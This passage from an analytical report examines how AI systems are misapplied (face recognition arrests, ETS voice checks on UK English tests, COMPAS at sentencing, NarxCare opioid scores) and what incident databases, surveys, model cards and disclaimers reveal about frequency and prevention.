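In most of these cases the software found similar faces, roughly as its makers designed it to do. The misapplication was treating a match as near-proof instead of a lead, often despite a written rule. Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, allows face recognition only as a source of leads, but Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 for a cheque fraud after a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank.

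On 6 November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge believed the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also saw good reason to think no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and a ruling at this stage does not settle what he did.

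Detroit's experience suggests that a search may yield little when police treat the result strictly as a lead. The city tightened its rules after a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, another man its police had wrongly arrested. BridgeDetroit reports that officers ran nine searches in one year, mostly for murders, assaults and robberies, and that only one produced an investigative lead.

### Voice recognition and the English tests

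In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* exposed organised cheating in the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), which many foreign students took to get British visas. Some test centres supplied fluent speakers to take the speaking test for candidates, and staff read out the answers to multiple-choice papers. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the test's American provider, then used voice recognition software to look for stand-ins in its recordings.

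ETS had never used the technology to detect cheating in this test, ran no pilot and used no control group, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019). Two trained listeners checked each recording the software flagged. ETS then reviewed the pattern at each test centre and changed some results to fit it.

| Stage | Result |
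|---|---|
| Software, all tests worldwide | Flagged 58,464 of 66,471 (88%) |
| Listeners, flagged tests | Confirmed 33,735 (58%) and had some doubt about 24,729 (42%) |
| ETS's final verdict, UK tests | 33,663 invalid (58%), 22,476 questionable (39%), 2,222 cleared (4%) |

The National Audit Office, which examines public spending in Britain, says that ETS found 97% of the UK tests invalid or questionable. The office reached 97% by adding two rounded figures, and its counts come to 96%. This share reflects the listeners and the review of test centres as well as the software, though people often attribute it to the software alone.

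A check that puts 96% of candidates under suspicion barely distinguishes between them. Suppose 60% of candidates had cheated and ETS caught them all. The other suspects, 36% of all candidates, would come from the 40% who were honest, so nine out of ten honest candidates would have come under suspicion. The 96% figure could be accurate only if almost everybody had cheated. It should have prompted the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, to ask for the check to be tested on candidates known to be honest.

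ETS labelled a result "questionable" when it lacked confidence in the score, for instance because the test centre had many invalid tests. The label was not an accusation, and people who received it kept their existing visas. The 58% of tests that ETS called invalid is therefore the fairer figure for accusations, and many of them were probably correct. Some 92% of the candidates with invalid tests had marks typical of fluent speakers, as expected if stand-ins took the tests. ETS found only 7% of overseas tests invalid, and criminal courts convicted 25 people of organising fraud. The National Audit Office concluded that cheating had happened on a large scale.

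It also found results that do not fit this explanation. About 100 people with invalid speaking tests had scored too low to study in Britain, which is strange if a fluent speaker had taken the test for them. Thousands of people under suspicion had scored below the required level in multiple-choice papers, although staff had supposedly given out the answers. The Home Office had not investigated either anomaly.

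The Home Office assumed it could trust ETS, the test's maker, to say who had cheated. Officials visited ETS and listened to some recordings, but for two years they cancelled visas without expert advice on the method. Later, an expert hired by the National Union of Students thought the software could have been wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's expert estimated that far fewer than 1% of the accusations were false.

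The expert who gave the lower estimate assumed that the software's error rate on TOEIC was 2%, the rate found in a pilot on a similar ETS language test. On that assumption, the 42% of flagged recordings that the listeners would not confirm came mostly from cheats who got the benefit of the doubt. But if the software was much less accurate on TOEIC, many of those recordings came from honest candidates, and the listeners may have wrongly confirmed recordings from others. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well the listeners performed.

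By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left Britain, including about 2,500 who were forcibly removed, though some left for unrelated reasons. In 2016 the courts held that the evidence was "narrowly" sufficient, so the accused had to answer it. Many could not appeal directly against the decision and had to argue that removal would breach their human rights. Others could appeal only from abroad, until the courts ruled in December 2017 that such appeals gave too little protection.

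Redress was limited and came case by case. People with invalid or questionable results won about 3,700 appeals, or 40% of those decided for one side or the other. Winning did not always mean that the person was innocent, because a judge could let someone stay for another reason, such as having a British child. The Home Office reviewed the first 385 appeals it lost and found that the person had proved their innocence in 17% and that cheating was not proven in 57%. It did not track the reasons it lost appeals after 2016. By March 2019, 477 people with invalid results had become British citizens. The Home Office obtained £1.6 million from the ETS subsidiary that had run the tests.

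### COMPAS at sentencing

The American company Northpointe, now part of equivant, designed the questionnaire-based program COMPAS to help prison and probation staff place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. COMPAS compares a person's criminal record and interview answers with data on other offenders and gives scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending.

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision. Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report with the scores included a warning that they were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge cited the scores, along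 with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation.

David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment. Accounts of the case sometimes confuse him with COMPAS's developer, who has said in an interview outside the case that he did not design it for sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) accepted that COMPAS was not designed for this use and requires reports to include a warning to judges about this.

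The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can live safely in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report containing the scores must include warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups instead of individuals, that some studies have raised concerns about how the scores classify minority offenders, and that nobody had validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

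The last warning concerns external validation, which produced mixed results elsewhere. A New York study found COMPAS's predictions satisfactory. In 2007, reviewers in California found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A later Californian study judged the general scale adequate but not the violence scale. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants in one Florida county were much more likely than White defendants to be wrongly rated as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

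Even a perfectly accurate risk score would help with only part of a judge's task, because judges also sentence people to punish them for what they did and to deter others. The chance that somebody will reoffend does not measure how much punishment they deserve. Being young and unemployed raises a COMPAS violence score, even for a person who has never been violent, yet many people would regard youth as a reason for a lighter sentence.

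The case for using such scores is that judges predict reoffending anyway, and without a tool they rely on intuition, which nobody can audit. The Wisconsin Supreme Court argued that a score gives judges more complete information and can help keep low-risk offenders out of prison, where contact with more dangerous prisoners may make them more likely to reoffend. It also expected judges to depart from a score that did not fit the person, as corrections staff do in about 10% of cases. These are good arguments for using a validated score to choose treatment or to send fewer people to prison, but much weaker ones for using it to justify a longer sentence.

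The court's limits are hard to apply because deciding whether someone can live safely in the community is often the same as deciding whether to imprison them. In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely on" it. Loomis's judge said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may have been right, but the nursing experiment suggests that a prediction can change how people interpret the rest of the evidence, so a judge may not know how much a score affected him.

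Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. The case is therefore poor evidence that the score lengthened Loomis's sentence, but better evidence of how a system's intended purpose can change. COMPAS's maker, equivant, now presents the ruling in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* under a headline saying that the court affirmed the tool's use in sentencing, although the text quotes the conditions. As with OpenAI's health features, the maker's promotion of the use makes it harder to call it a misapplication.

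### NarxCare and the fear of prosecution

American states keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and nearly all states require clinicians to check them. NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, turns a patient's record into a few three-digit scores, including one for the risk of an overdose. At least 20 states use it, according to Awesome Capital's *Hidden formulas, high stakes* (2025). Bamboo Health says clinicians should not base decisions on the scores alone.

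Doctors have a reason to follow the scores even if they doubt them. If a doctor prescribes an opioid to a patient with a high score who then overdoses, investigators can find the prescription in the database and question it. If the doctor refuses a patient who is in real pain, there is little for anyone to investigate. Oliva argues in *Dosing Discrimination* that these systems were designed for law enforcement agencies, which paid for them and also search the databases for targets. A score that is officially advice can then work almost as a decision. This differs from the over-reliance in the experiments because a doctor may think the score is wrong and still follow it for self-protection, so a warning about its accuracy would not help much.

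NarxCare's score may be a poor guide to a patient's risk. Oliva lists proxies that include how many doctors prescribe for a patient, how the patient pays and how far they travel for treatment. Someone with cancer or a rare disease may see many specialists in distant cities. Cochran and colleagues compared the scores with questionnaire answers from patients in Ohio and Indiana about their own drug use, and found 17% false positives and 13% false negatives. People who were disabled or in severe pain were more likely to get a score that was too high. The comparison does not show how well the score predicts overdoses.

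Some patients learn about the score only when they don't get a prescription. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes a woman named Amirault who had been refused the opioid Percocet but had never heard of a Narx Score. She is convinced that having operations and seeing many doctors counted against her. She may be right, but doctors can refuse an opioid for other reasons, and her account doesn't show which reason applied. I know of no count of the refusals that NarxCare caused.

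Clinicians and patients have asked the Food and Drug Administration to regulate NarxCare as a medical device. The agency rejected a recall request because it does not take enforcement action in response to petitions, but it said it would investigate, according to Inside Health Policy. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) notes that regulating the software could put the agency in conflict with state laws.

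### Wrongs to individuals and burdens on groups

Denying people a fair chance to contest an output wrongs them even when the output is correct. An accused person can usually see the evidence and reply to it. Loomis, however, could check the 21 answers about his record but not how the program weighed them, and a pain patient has no hearing at all. Students accused of cheating faced recordings that had lost their original time, date and location stamps, which made it hard to show that a voice belonged to someone else.

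Social harm reaches people the system never assessed. When the Home Office withdrew the licences of 75 colleges and a university in 2014, their students had to find new courses whichever English test they had taken. It wrote to 4,795 students who needed help. In Cleveland, police applied to search the home of a murder suspect named Tolbert without telling the judge that they had relied on face recognition. ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns* reports that the trial judge excluded the evidence they found there and that prosecutors appealed. If Tolbert is guilty, the loss of that evidence may let a murderer go free.

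Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match are Black, and the ACLU points to tests in which the technology produced more false matches for people of colour, women, and the young and old. However, Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the best-ranked programs now show very small differences between groups. Better software could therefore spread the errors more evenly, but it would not stop police from treating a lookalike as the culprit, and several recent victims, including Dillon, are White. Loss of trust is harder to establish. Patients say that monitoring makes them feel stigmatised, but none of this evidence measures whether people now avoid doctors, police or British universities as a result.

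### The cases that courts never see

A person can challenge a face match only if they know about it. Police may use a match to find a suspect and then build the case on a confession or property they discover later. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* explains that the defence then sees the later evidence but not the match that led to it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 815* describes defendants who did not know that face recognition had contributed to their arrest.

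The count of fifteen is a minimum, partly because the known victims are people who could prove they were somewhere else. An innocent person who was alone at home that evening, or who pleaded guilty to get out of jail, would not appear on the ACLU's list. Even strong cases can take years to surface. Kentucky police arrested Osorio in 2024, but the ACLU had not named him by the spring of 2026 and did not include Kentucky in its list of states that June.

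Correct matches are also missing from the lawsuits, because nobody sues when a match leads police to the right person. The lawsuits therefore show how the worst cases happened, but not what share of matches are wrong.

Inquiries can avoid some of this bias. The National Audit Office looked at everyone who had taken the English test, including thousands who left Britain without appealing, and so found anomalies that no single appeal would have revealed. Appeal courts see far less because they choose cases for the legal question. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that it could not judge the research on COMPAS. Harm from NarxCare is the least likely to reach a court, because a patient who leaves without a prescription has been harmed but has no arrest, cancelled visa or sentence to challenge.

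## What incident databases and surveys say about frequency

Lawsuits and inquiries examine a few cases in detail. Incident databases cover thousands, mostly from news reports, and in surveys, people report how they use AI. Neither the databases nor the surveys can establish how often misapplication harms people, but the databases show which harms get attention and how differently researchers can classify the same event.

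### How the databases are compiled

McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 because companies had no shared record of AI failures and kept repeating the same mistakes. People submit news reports, and editors review them. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), the database opened in November 2020 and had more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, 279 of them added that year.

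The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, also relies on human reviewers. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead groups news reports automatically. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) excluded the OECD's monitor from *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* for that reason and because it defines an incident more broadly.

The number of entries is a poor measure of how many people were harmed. Hoffmann notes that some entries describe one event and others combine several related ones, so an entry might cover a single crash or a program that scored thousands of defendants.

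Researchers then label the entries by type of harm or cause. News reports seldom contain the technical details this requires. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, say that outsiders rarely know the exact cause of an incident, so coders must infer it. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page describes their scheme, in which coders mark each cause as "known" or "potential". The most common known technical cause is "generalization failure", with 68 incidents. This label is the closest to misapplication, because a system used in new conditions often fails to generalise, but it can also cover failures in conditions the system's maker planned for.

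### Hoffmann's six mechanisms

Hoffmann, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identified six mechanisms by which AI leads to harm. She drew them from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database that CSET had already annotated.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds a system to do harm | An app that makes fake nude pictures of real people |
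| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions | Forum users who cloned celebrities' voices to spread hate |
| Attack on an AI system | An attacker compromises the system | Prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | A program that miscalculated disabled people's care hours |
| Failure of human oversight | A supervisor does not catch or overrule an error | Drivers who stop watching the road |
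| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects where people use it | Scheduling software that gave Starbucks staff unpredictable hours |

CSET had not chosen its original incidents at random, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann checked the categories on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures contributed to 89 of them (45%) and were by far the most common mechanism. In 48 incidents (24%), she could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because the reports did not identify the underlying model. The shares overlap because one incident can involve several mechanisms. With a sample this size, the 45% could by chance be about 7 percentage points above or below the true share for the whole database.

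Hoffmann takes the 89 failures as a sign that organisations keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve. Some of them probably fit that description. But a system can also make a mistake at a task it usually does well, so 45% is not an estimate of the share of incidents that involved misapplication.

### Where misapplication falls in this scheme

None of the six mechanisms corresponds to misapplication. Hoffmann's "AI misuse" covers only people who intend harm, so it excludes students who use AI for their homework, her example of misuse without malice. Coders therefore have to put an honest misapplication under one of the three unintentional mechanisms, and their choice depends on which part of the incident they consider most important.

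Hoffmann classifies as AI failures at least 11 wrongful arrests that followed face recognition matches. Most could equally count as failed oversight, since police treated a match as near-proof when it was only a lead. She also puts COMPAS under AI failure because of ProPublica's findings about racial bias, although judges were using it for sentencing, which its maker had not designed it for. She lists crashes involving driver assistance under both AI failure and failed oversight.

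How an incident is classified can depend heavily on the details, as the British English-test case shows. Hoffmann calls it a failure of human oversight and attributes the 97% of results under suspicion to the voice recognition software alone. But the listeners had doubts about 42% of the recordings the software flagged, so they disagreed with it more than her account suggests. Someone who knew this might instead blame the decision to use the software for a new purpose without a pilot.

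Hoffmann's main examples of integration harm involve systems used for their intended purpose, although her definition, harm from a working system in a "mismatched context", sounds closest to misapplication. Chicago's police, for example, used ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system. An evaluation in 2024 found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the previous number, and that officers then responded more slowly to emergency calls. The slower responses were a side effect of using the system as designed, and better gunshot detection might not have prevented them.

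### Does harm depend on how capable the model is?

Hoffmann also claims that the risk of harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with models' capabilities. She supports this with examples of harm from simple, single-purpose systems and does not calculate a correlation. In one example, Arkansas used a program to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. The program handled diabetes and cerebral palsy incorrectly, and its calculations were wrong for more than 19% of recipients. Neither the state nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

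Such examples show that a system does not have to be advanced to do serious harm, which is enough to support her practical conclusion that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would miss important risks. They don't establish how harm correlates with how advanced a system is, since simple systems may account for many incidents only because people have used them widely for years. Suppose a simple program and an advanced model each cause 10 incidents, but people have used the program 10 million times and the model 1 million times. The model is then ten times as likely to cause an incident per use.

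A weak correlation could also hide two strong effects that roughly cancel out, if better models make fewer mistakes but people check them less.

### The 9,001 incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's monitor into a set of 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, grouped reports of the same event and labelled each incident. Its labels agreed closely with a human coder's on 100 incidents, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the model applied the codebook much as a person would, but the comparison did not test whether the news reports were accurate.

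Each incident received one of 24 risk types, including "overreliance and unsafe use", which the codebook defines as users trusting or depending on a system inappropriately. The researchers' published results imply that this type is uncommon, accounting for at most about 106, or just under 6%, of the 1,901 incidents they could match to companies' filings with the US securities regulator. This limit follows because companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for at most 38 overreliance incidents, and those made up at least 36% of the overreliance incidents in the matched group.

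This figure is low partly because each incident can have only one risk type. If a patient delays treatment because of a chatbot's false answer, a coder may choose "false or misleading information". A wrongful arrest after a bad face match may go under "lack of capability or robustness". In both cases someone also relied on the system too much. The matched incidents also leave out private companies such as OpenAI. The full dataset links OpenAI to more incidents than any company with filings except Alphabet, Google's parent.

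The separate code for intended purpose would catch some of these cases, but its "misuse" label covers both honest error and malice. Malicious use accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents, so a simple count of "misuse" could reflect fraud more than misapplication. The dataset also records risk type, so researchers could get a better estimate by counting only the misuse incidents that are not labelled malicious. The result would still depend on how coders understood each system's purpose, and they might reasonably disagree about whether asking ChatGPT to interpret a blood test is misuse.

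The AI Incident Database uses almost the same list of risk types. According to its *MIT* page, software has labelled 988 of its incidents using these types. The table compares the shares of two broad risk groups in each collection.

| Collection | Incidents | System failures and limitations | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 988 | 26% | 29% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, all incidents | 9,001 | 13% | 43% |
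| Allmendinger and colleagues, matched to company filings | 1,901 | 30% | 8% |

The first two collections differ in their sources, dates and coding, any of which could help explain the gap between them. The last two use the same coding and differ only in which incidents the researchers kept. Malicious use looks like the largest problem in the full set but a minor one among companies that file with the regulator, mainly because reports of scams and deepfakes often do not name a company.

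Overreliance is rare in the AI Incident Database too. The five most common risk groups account for 948 of the 988 incidents, which leaves 40 for human-computer interaction and for socioeconomic and environmental harms combined. The database's definition of overreliance includes both inappropriate use in a medical emergency and emotional dependence on a chatbot, so not all overreliance incidents would be misapplication.

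Li and colleagues hand-labelled 499 incidents involving generative AI and traced most of them to problems with how people used the systems. This result is compatible with Hoffmann's, although the two seem opposed, because Li and colleagues counted malicious use, which they found to be common, as a use problem and left out older systems such as risk scores and driver assistance.

### Doctors who use unauthorised AI

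Surveys can find uses that never reach the news. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, July 2026) studied doctors' use of AI tools that neither regulators nor employers had approved for the purpose. A polling company invited 557 doctors who used AI in their work, and 357 completed the survey between December 2023 and January 2024.

In their written survey answers, some doctors said they used ChatGPT through personal accounts and on private devices, although the researchers had not asked about unauthorised tools. They had asked, for instance, "How has AI changed the way you perform your work tasks?" and what had influenced the doctors' decision whether to use AI. The researchers had not expected doctors to report this use, and restarted their analysis to examine it.

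Some doctors discussed diagnoses with ChatGPT as they would with a colleague, particularly for rare conditions and puzzling symptoms. One entered a patient's history, examination findings and test results, without identifying details, and received a list of possible diagnoses. Another used it to turn complicated radiology reports into letters patients could understand. Others used it to keep up with research or out of curiosity, and several had programmed their own tools.

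The survey cannot show what share of doctors do this, and Petersson and colleagues say they did not aim to measure it. Doctors who did not use AI could not take part, and those interested in technology were probably more likely to respond. Some doctors who did not mention ChatGPT may still have used it, because nobody asked them about it. The answers are almost three years old, and the tools and hospitals' rules have changed since.

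Unauthorised use differs from misapplication. Rewriting a report in plain language is an ordinary task for a chatbot, even where a hospital forbids it. A mistake could still mislead a patient. Choosing between diagnoses is closer to misapplication, because ChatGPT had not undergone the assessment that European law requires for diagnostic software. Doctors can also misapply a product that their hospital has approved, and a survey of unauthorised tools would not count those cases. The study did not examine whether any patient came to harm.

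### What a survey question can measure

The wording of a question matters just as much in surveys of drivers and office workers. Asking drivers whether they feel comfortable treating their car as self-driving measures an attitude, and some who say yes may still watch the road. Asking whether they read a phone during their last trip comes closer to measuring behaviour, but people may forget or be reluctant to admit it. Employees can say whether they have broken their employer's rules on AI only if they know the rules.

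Surveys also tend to count the people who do something, while the risk depends on how often they do it. Suppose 30% of drivers say they have read their phone while using driver assistance, and each of them does so on one trip in 100. If all drivers make the same number of trips, it happens on 0.3% of trips. Similarly, the poll in which 32% of American adults reported using chatbots for health information does not show how many questions they asked, how many answers were wrong or how many people acted on them.

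### Why the counts do not give a rate

To calculate a rate of harm, researchers need to know how many times people misapplied a system and how many of those uses harmed someone. Incident databases contain some of the harmful cases, and surveys give a rough idea of how many people use a tool. Dividing one by the other would be meaningless because they cover different people, countries and periods.

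News coverage also distorts comparisons between types of harm. Suppose there are 1,000 serious crashes and 1 million wrong medical answers, and journalists report 90% of the crashes but only one in 10,000 of the answers. A database built from those reports would contain 900 crashes and 100 wrong answers, although wrong answers were 1,000 times as common. Harms that build up slowly, such as a doctor's loss of skill, may not appear because there is no single event to report.

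Companies know about some incidents that journalists miss, but they have a reason not to disclose them. McGregor points out that a company's written record of harm can become evidence against it in court. Allmendinger and colleagues found only 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents in the filings of the companies involved.

Trends are also hard to interpret. If incidents rise by 50% while use doubles, incidents per use fall by a quarter. The latest figures tend to be too low because incidents take time to reach the databases. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the typical gap between the start of the harm and the date on the record was 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents it was more than 485 days.

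Even the number of harmful cases depends on the coders' rules. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as though this had been the wrong decision. CSET was stricter and required a direct link between an AI system's behaviour and the harm. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* show 15 annotated incidents in health and social work, of which 7 met CSET's definition of AI harm.

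### Data that would give a rate

The most direct way to measure how often AI systems are misapplied would be to sample uses at random instead of collecting incidents. A hospital could sample the times staff ran a diagnostic program and check whether each patient and clinical question fit the product's label. It could then compare the patients' outcomes with those of similar patients whose doctors had not used the program. This would show how common misapplication was and how much harm it added.

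If harm is rare, the sample would have to be large. If one misapplication in 10,000 seriously injures someone, researchers would need to examine about 30,000 misapplications for a 95% chance of finding even one injury. A smaller sample could still measure how often people misapply the system and rule out a high rate of injury.

For driver assistance, carmakers would need to publish how many miles people drive with the system on, and how many of those are driven without watching the road or outside the system's operational design domain. Chatbot makers could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of conversations, with privacy safeguards, but would also have to ask some users what they did next. The Arkansas case shows that investigators can establish a real error rate, 19% in that case, when they can examine a system and its effect on everyone it was applied to, though that rate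 is for the task the program was built for.

Fuller reporting by companies would help researchers find rare and serious cases, but calculating a rate would also require data on how much the systems are used. McGregor contrasts AI with aviation, where people report failures because they trust that the reports will be used to prevent more. He recommends that governments start by collecting reports of AI security incidents, which companies are less likely to oppose. That may be the most realistic first step, but it would miss most cases of misapplication, such as a doctor trusting the wrong tool, because they involve no security breach.

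## Evidence on warnings, documentation and technical limits

Makers and operators can try to prevent misapplication without knowing exactly how common it is. They can describe what a system is for, warn and train the people who use it, build limits into the software, or test it before relying on it in a new setting.

### What model cards tell operators

Google researchers proposed model cards in 2019, and the cards are now standard on Hugging Face, a large public library of AI models. Developers list uses they advise against under "out-of-scope use", the section of the card that deals most directly with misapplication.

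Many developers don't document their models' limitations or out-of-scope uses. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 74% described the model's training, but only 17% had a section on limitations. Of the sections on uses, 8% mentioned improper or out-of-scope uses. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found that roughly 60% of 100 cards mentioned out-of-scope uses. The second sample was small and the two teams used different methods, so the higher figure doesn't prove that cards have improved. The 2025 paper also found information on usage under 97 different headings, so a reader comparing several models could easily miss it.

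In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found almost no relation between the number of downloads and how much the documentation covered among the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a model card, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy, which sets out prohibited uses.

When developers exclude uses, they are often vague. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, read 265 documents that discussed ethics and found that about 27% listed out-of-scope uses. Roughly half of these exclusions concerned critical tasks. The developer of a model that guesses personality from text advised against using it for critical judgements about people in employment, education or law, which is specific enough for an employer to act on.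 Another developer excluded production use "without adequate assessment of risks", which leaves operators to decide what is adequate.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 95 developers who build software on other people's models, and about 38% rated documentation as critical when choosing a model. When information was missing, developers searched elsewhere, ran their own tests or switched to another model. Only about 5% of the developers invited took part, and those who did may be unusually careful. An expert quoted in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) doubted that many people would read a whole model card in advance while doing their jobs. A nurse or police officer who uses a finished product may never see the card for the model inside it.

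Ajibode and colleagues also surveyed 50 people who publish models, and nearly two-thirds of those who answered said time pressure often or always kept them from documenting models completely. But one of Liang's co-authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in an average of 40 minutes each. Describing a model therefore takes little time, although finding out where it fails can take much longer.

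Adding these model cards raised downloads by 29% in one batch of 16 models but made no clear difference in another batch of 26. The experiment measured downloads, not how people used the models, so it could not show whether cards reduce misapplication. A card does not block useful applications, but a vague exclusion may discourage careful operators while careless ones ignore it.

### Medical disclaimers and general warnings

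Chatbots have largely stopped attaching medical disclaimers to their answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The only 2022 model tested included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions, at 2.5%.

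Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, so this decline does not show that chatbots stopped giving it. For someone with chest pain, advice to call an ambulance is more useful than a reminder that the adviser is an AI. The researchers also used the models through a programming interface, so they did not measure any permanent notice in a chat window.

The paper reports a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, to 1.05% in 2025, but this average does not match its results for individual models. One of the four models from that year included disclaimers with 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, so the average would be near 10% even if the other three included none.

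The loss of disclaimers matters only if disclaimers change what people do. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this with 186 medical students, who diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that supported a different diagnosis. They changed their answers 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier studies, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce.

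A disclaimer did help in one part of *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment with about 400 American adults. Participants answered difficult logic questions, saw advice from a language model and could then change their answers. Half of the advice was wrong by design. One group saw a disclaimer under each piece of advice, beginning "Remember to verify this information". Another saw words highlighted in red where the model's uncertainty was high, and a third saw an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

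The first two columns of figures below show how people responded when the advice differed from their first answer. The last two apply those rates to 100 such disagreements to show how each measure's value depends on the quality of the advice.

| Version of the advice | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Good responses if 50 of 100 pieces of advice are helpful | Good responses if 90 of 100 are helpful |
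|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 55 | 64 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 64 | 70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 57 | 53 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 63% | 61 | 59 |

Highlighting slightly improves the total when half of the advice is unhelpful, but reduces it from 64 to 53 when most of the advice is good. A measure that seems protective in an experiment where the advice is often wrong could therefore do harm with a system that is usually right. These totals are only illustrative, because the drops in how often people followed helpful advice could be due to chance, and people might behave differently if the advice were better.

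The disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved the balance between following helpful and unhelpful advice, and it did so only on the logic questions. No measure clearly improved this balance when participants estimated quantities. Most participants finished in about ten minutes, and the researchers expect users to stop noticing a fixed warning after seeing it many times.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this and other research and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In one study the paper describes, such information helped people detect errors in tasks from three fields. A college using the program that estimates children's reading level would learn more from "this program underestimates adults" than from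 "this program can make mistakes".

Links to sources can reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier. Explanations on their own can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

A maker can also warn the model instead of the user. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* describes a test with 300 medical queries, each containing one invented detail, such as a nonexistent disease. Chatbots sometimes described the invented diseases as real, but a one-line caution in the prompt sharply reduced such errors. The caution works even if the user never sees it, though the test covered only false details in the question.

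### Training people to use AI

Knowledge of the subject gives people some protection against wrong outputs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

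*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree more often with incorrect AI outputs, and that people defer more when an output is hard to check. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with trainee radiologists, those with more training were much less likely to accept misleading estimates. An operator who moves a system to a task that staff know less well therefore weakens supervision when the system is least tested.

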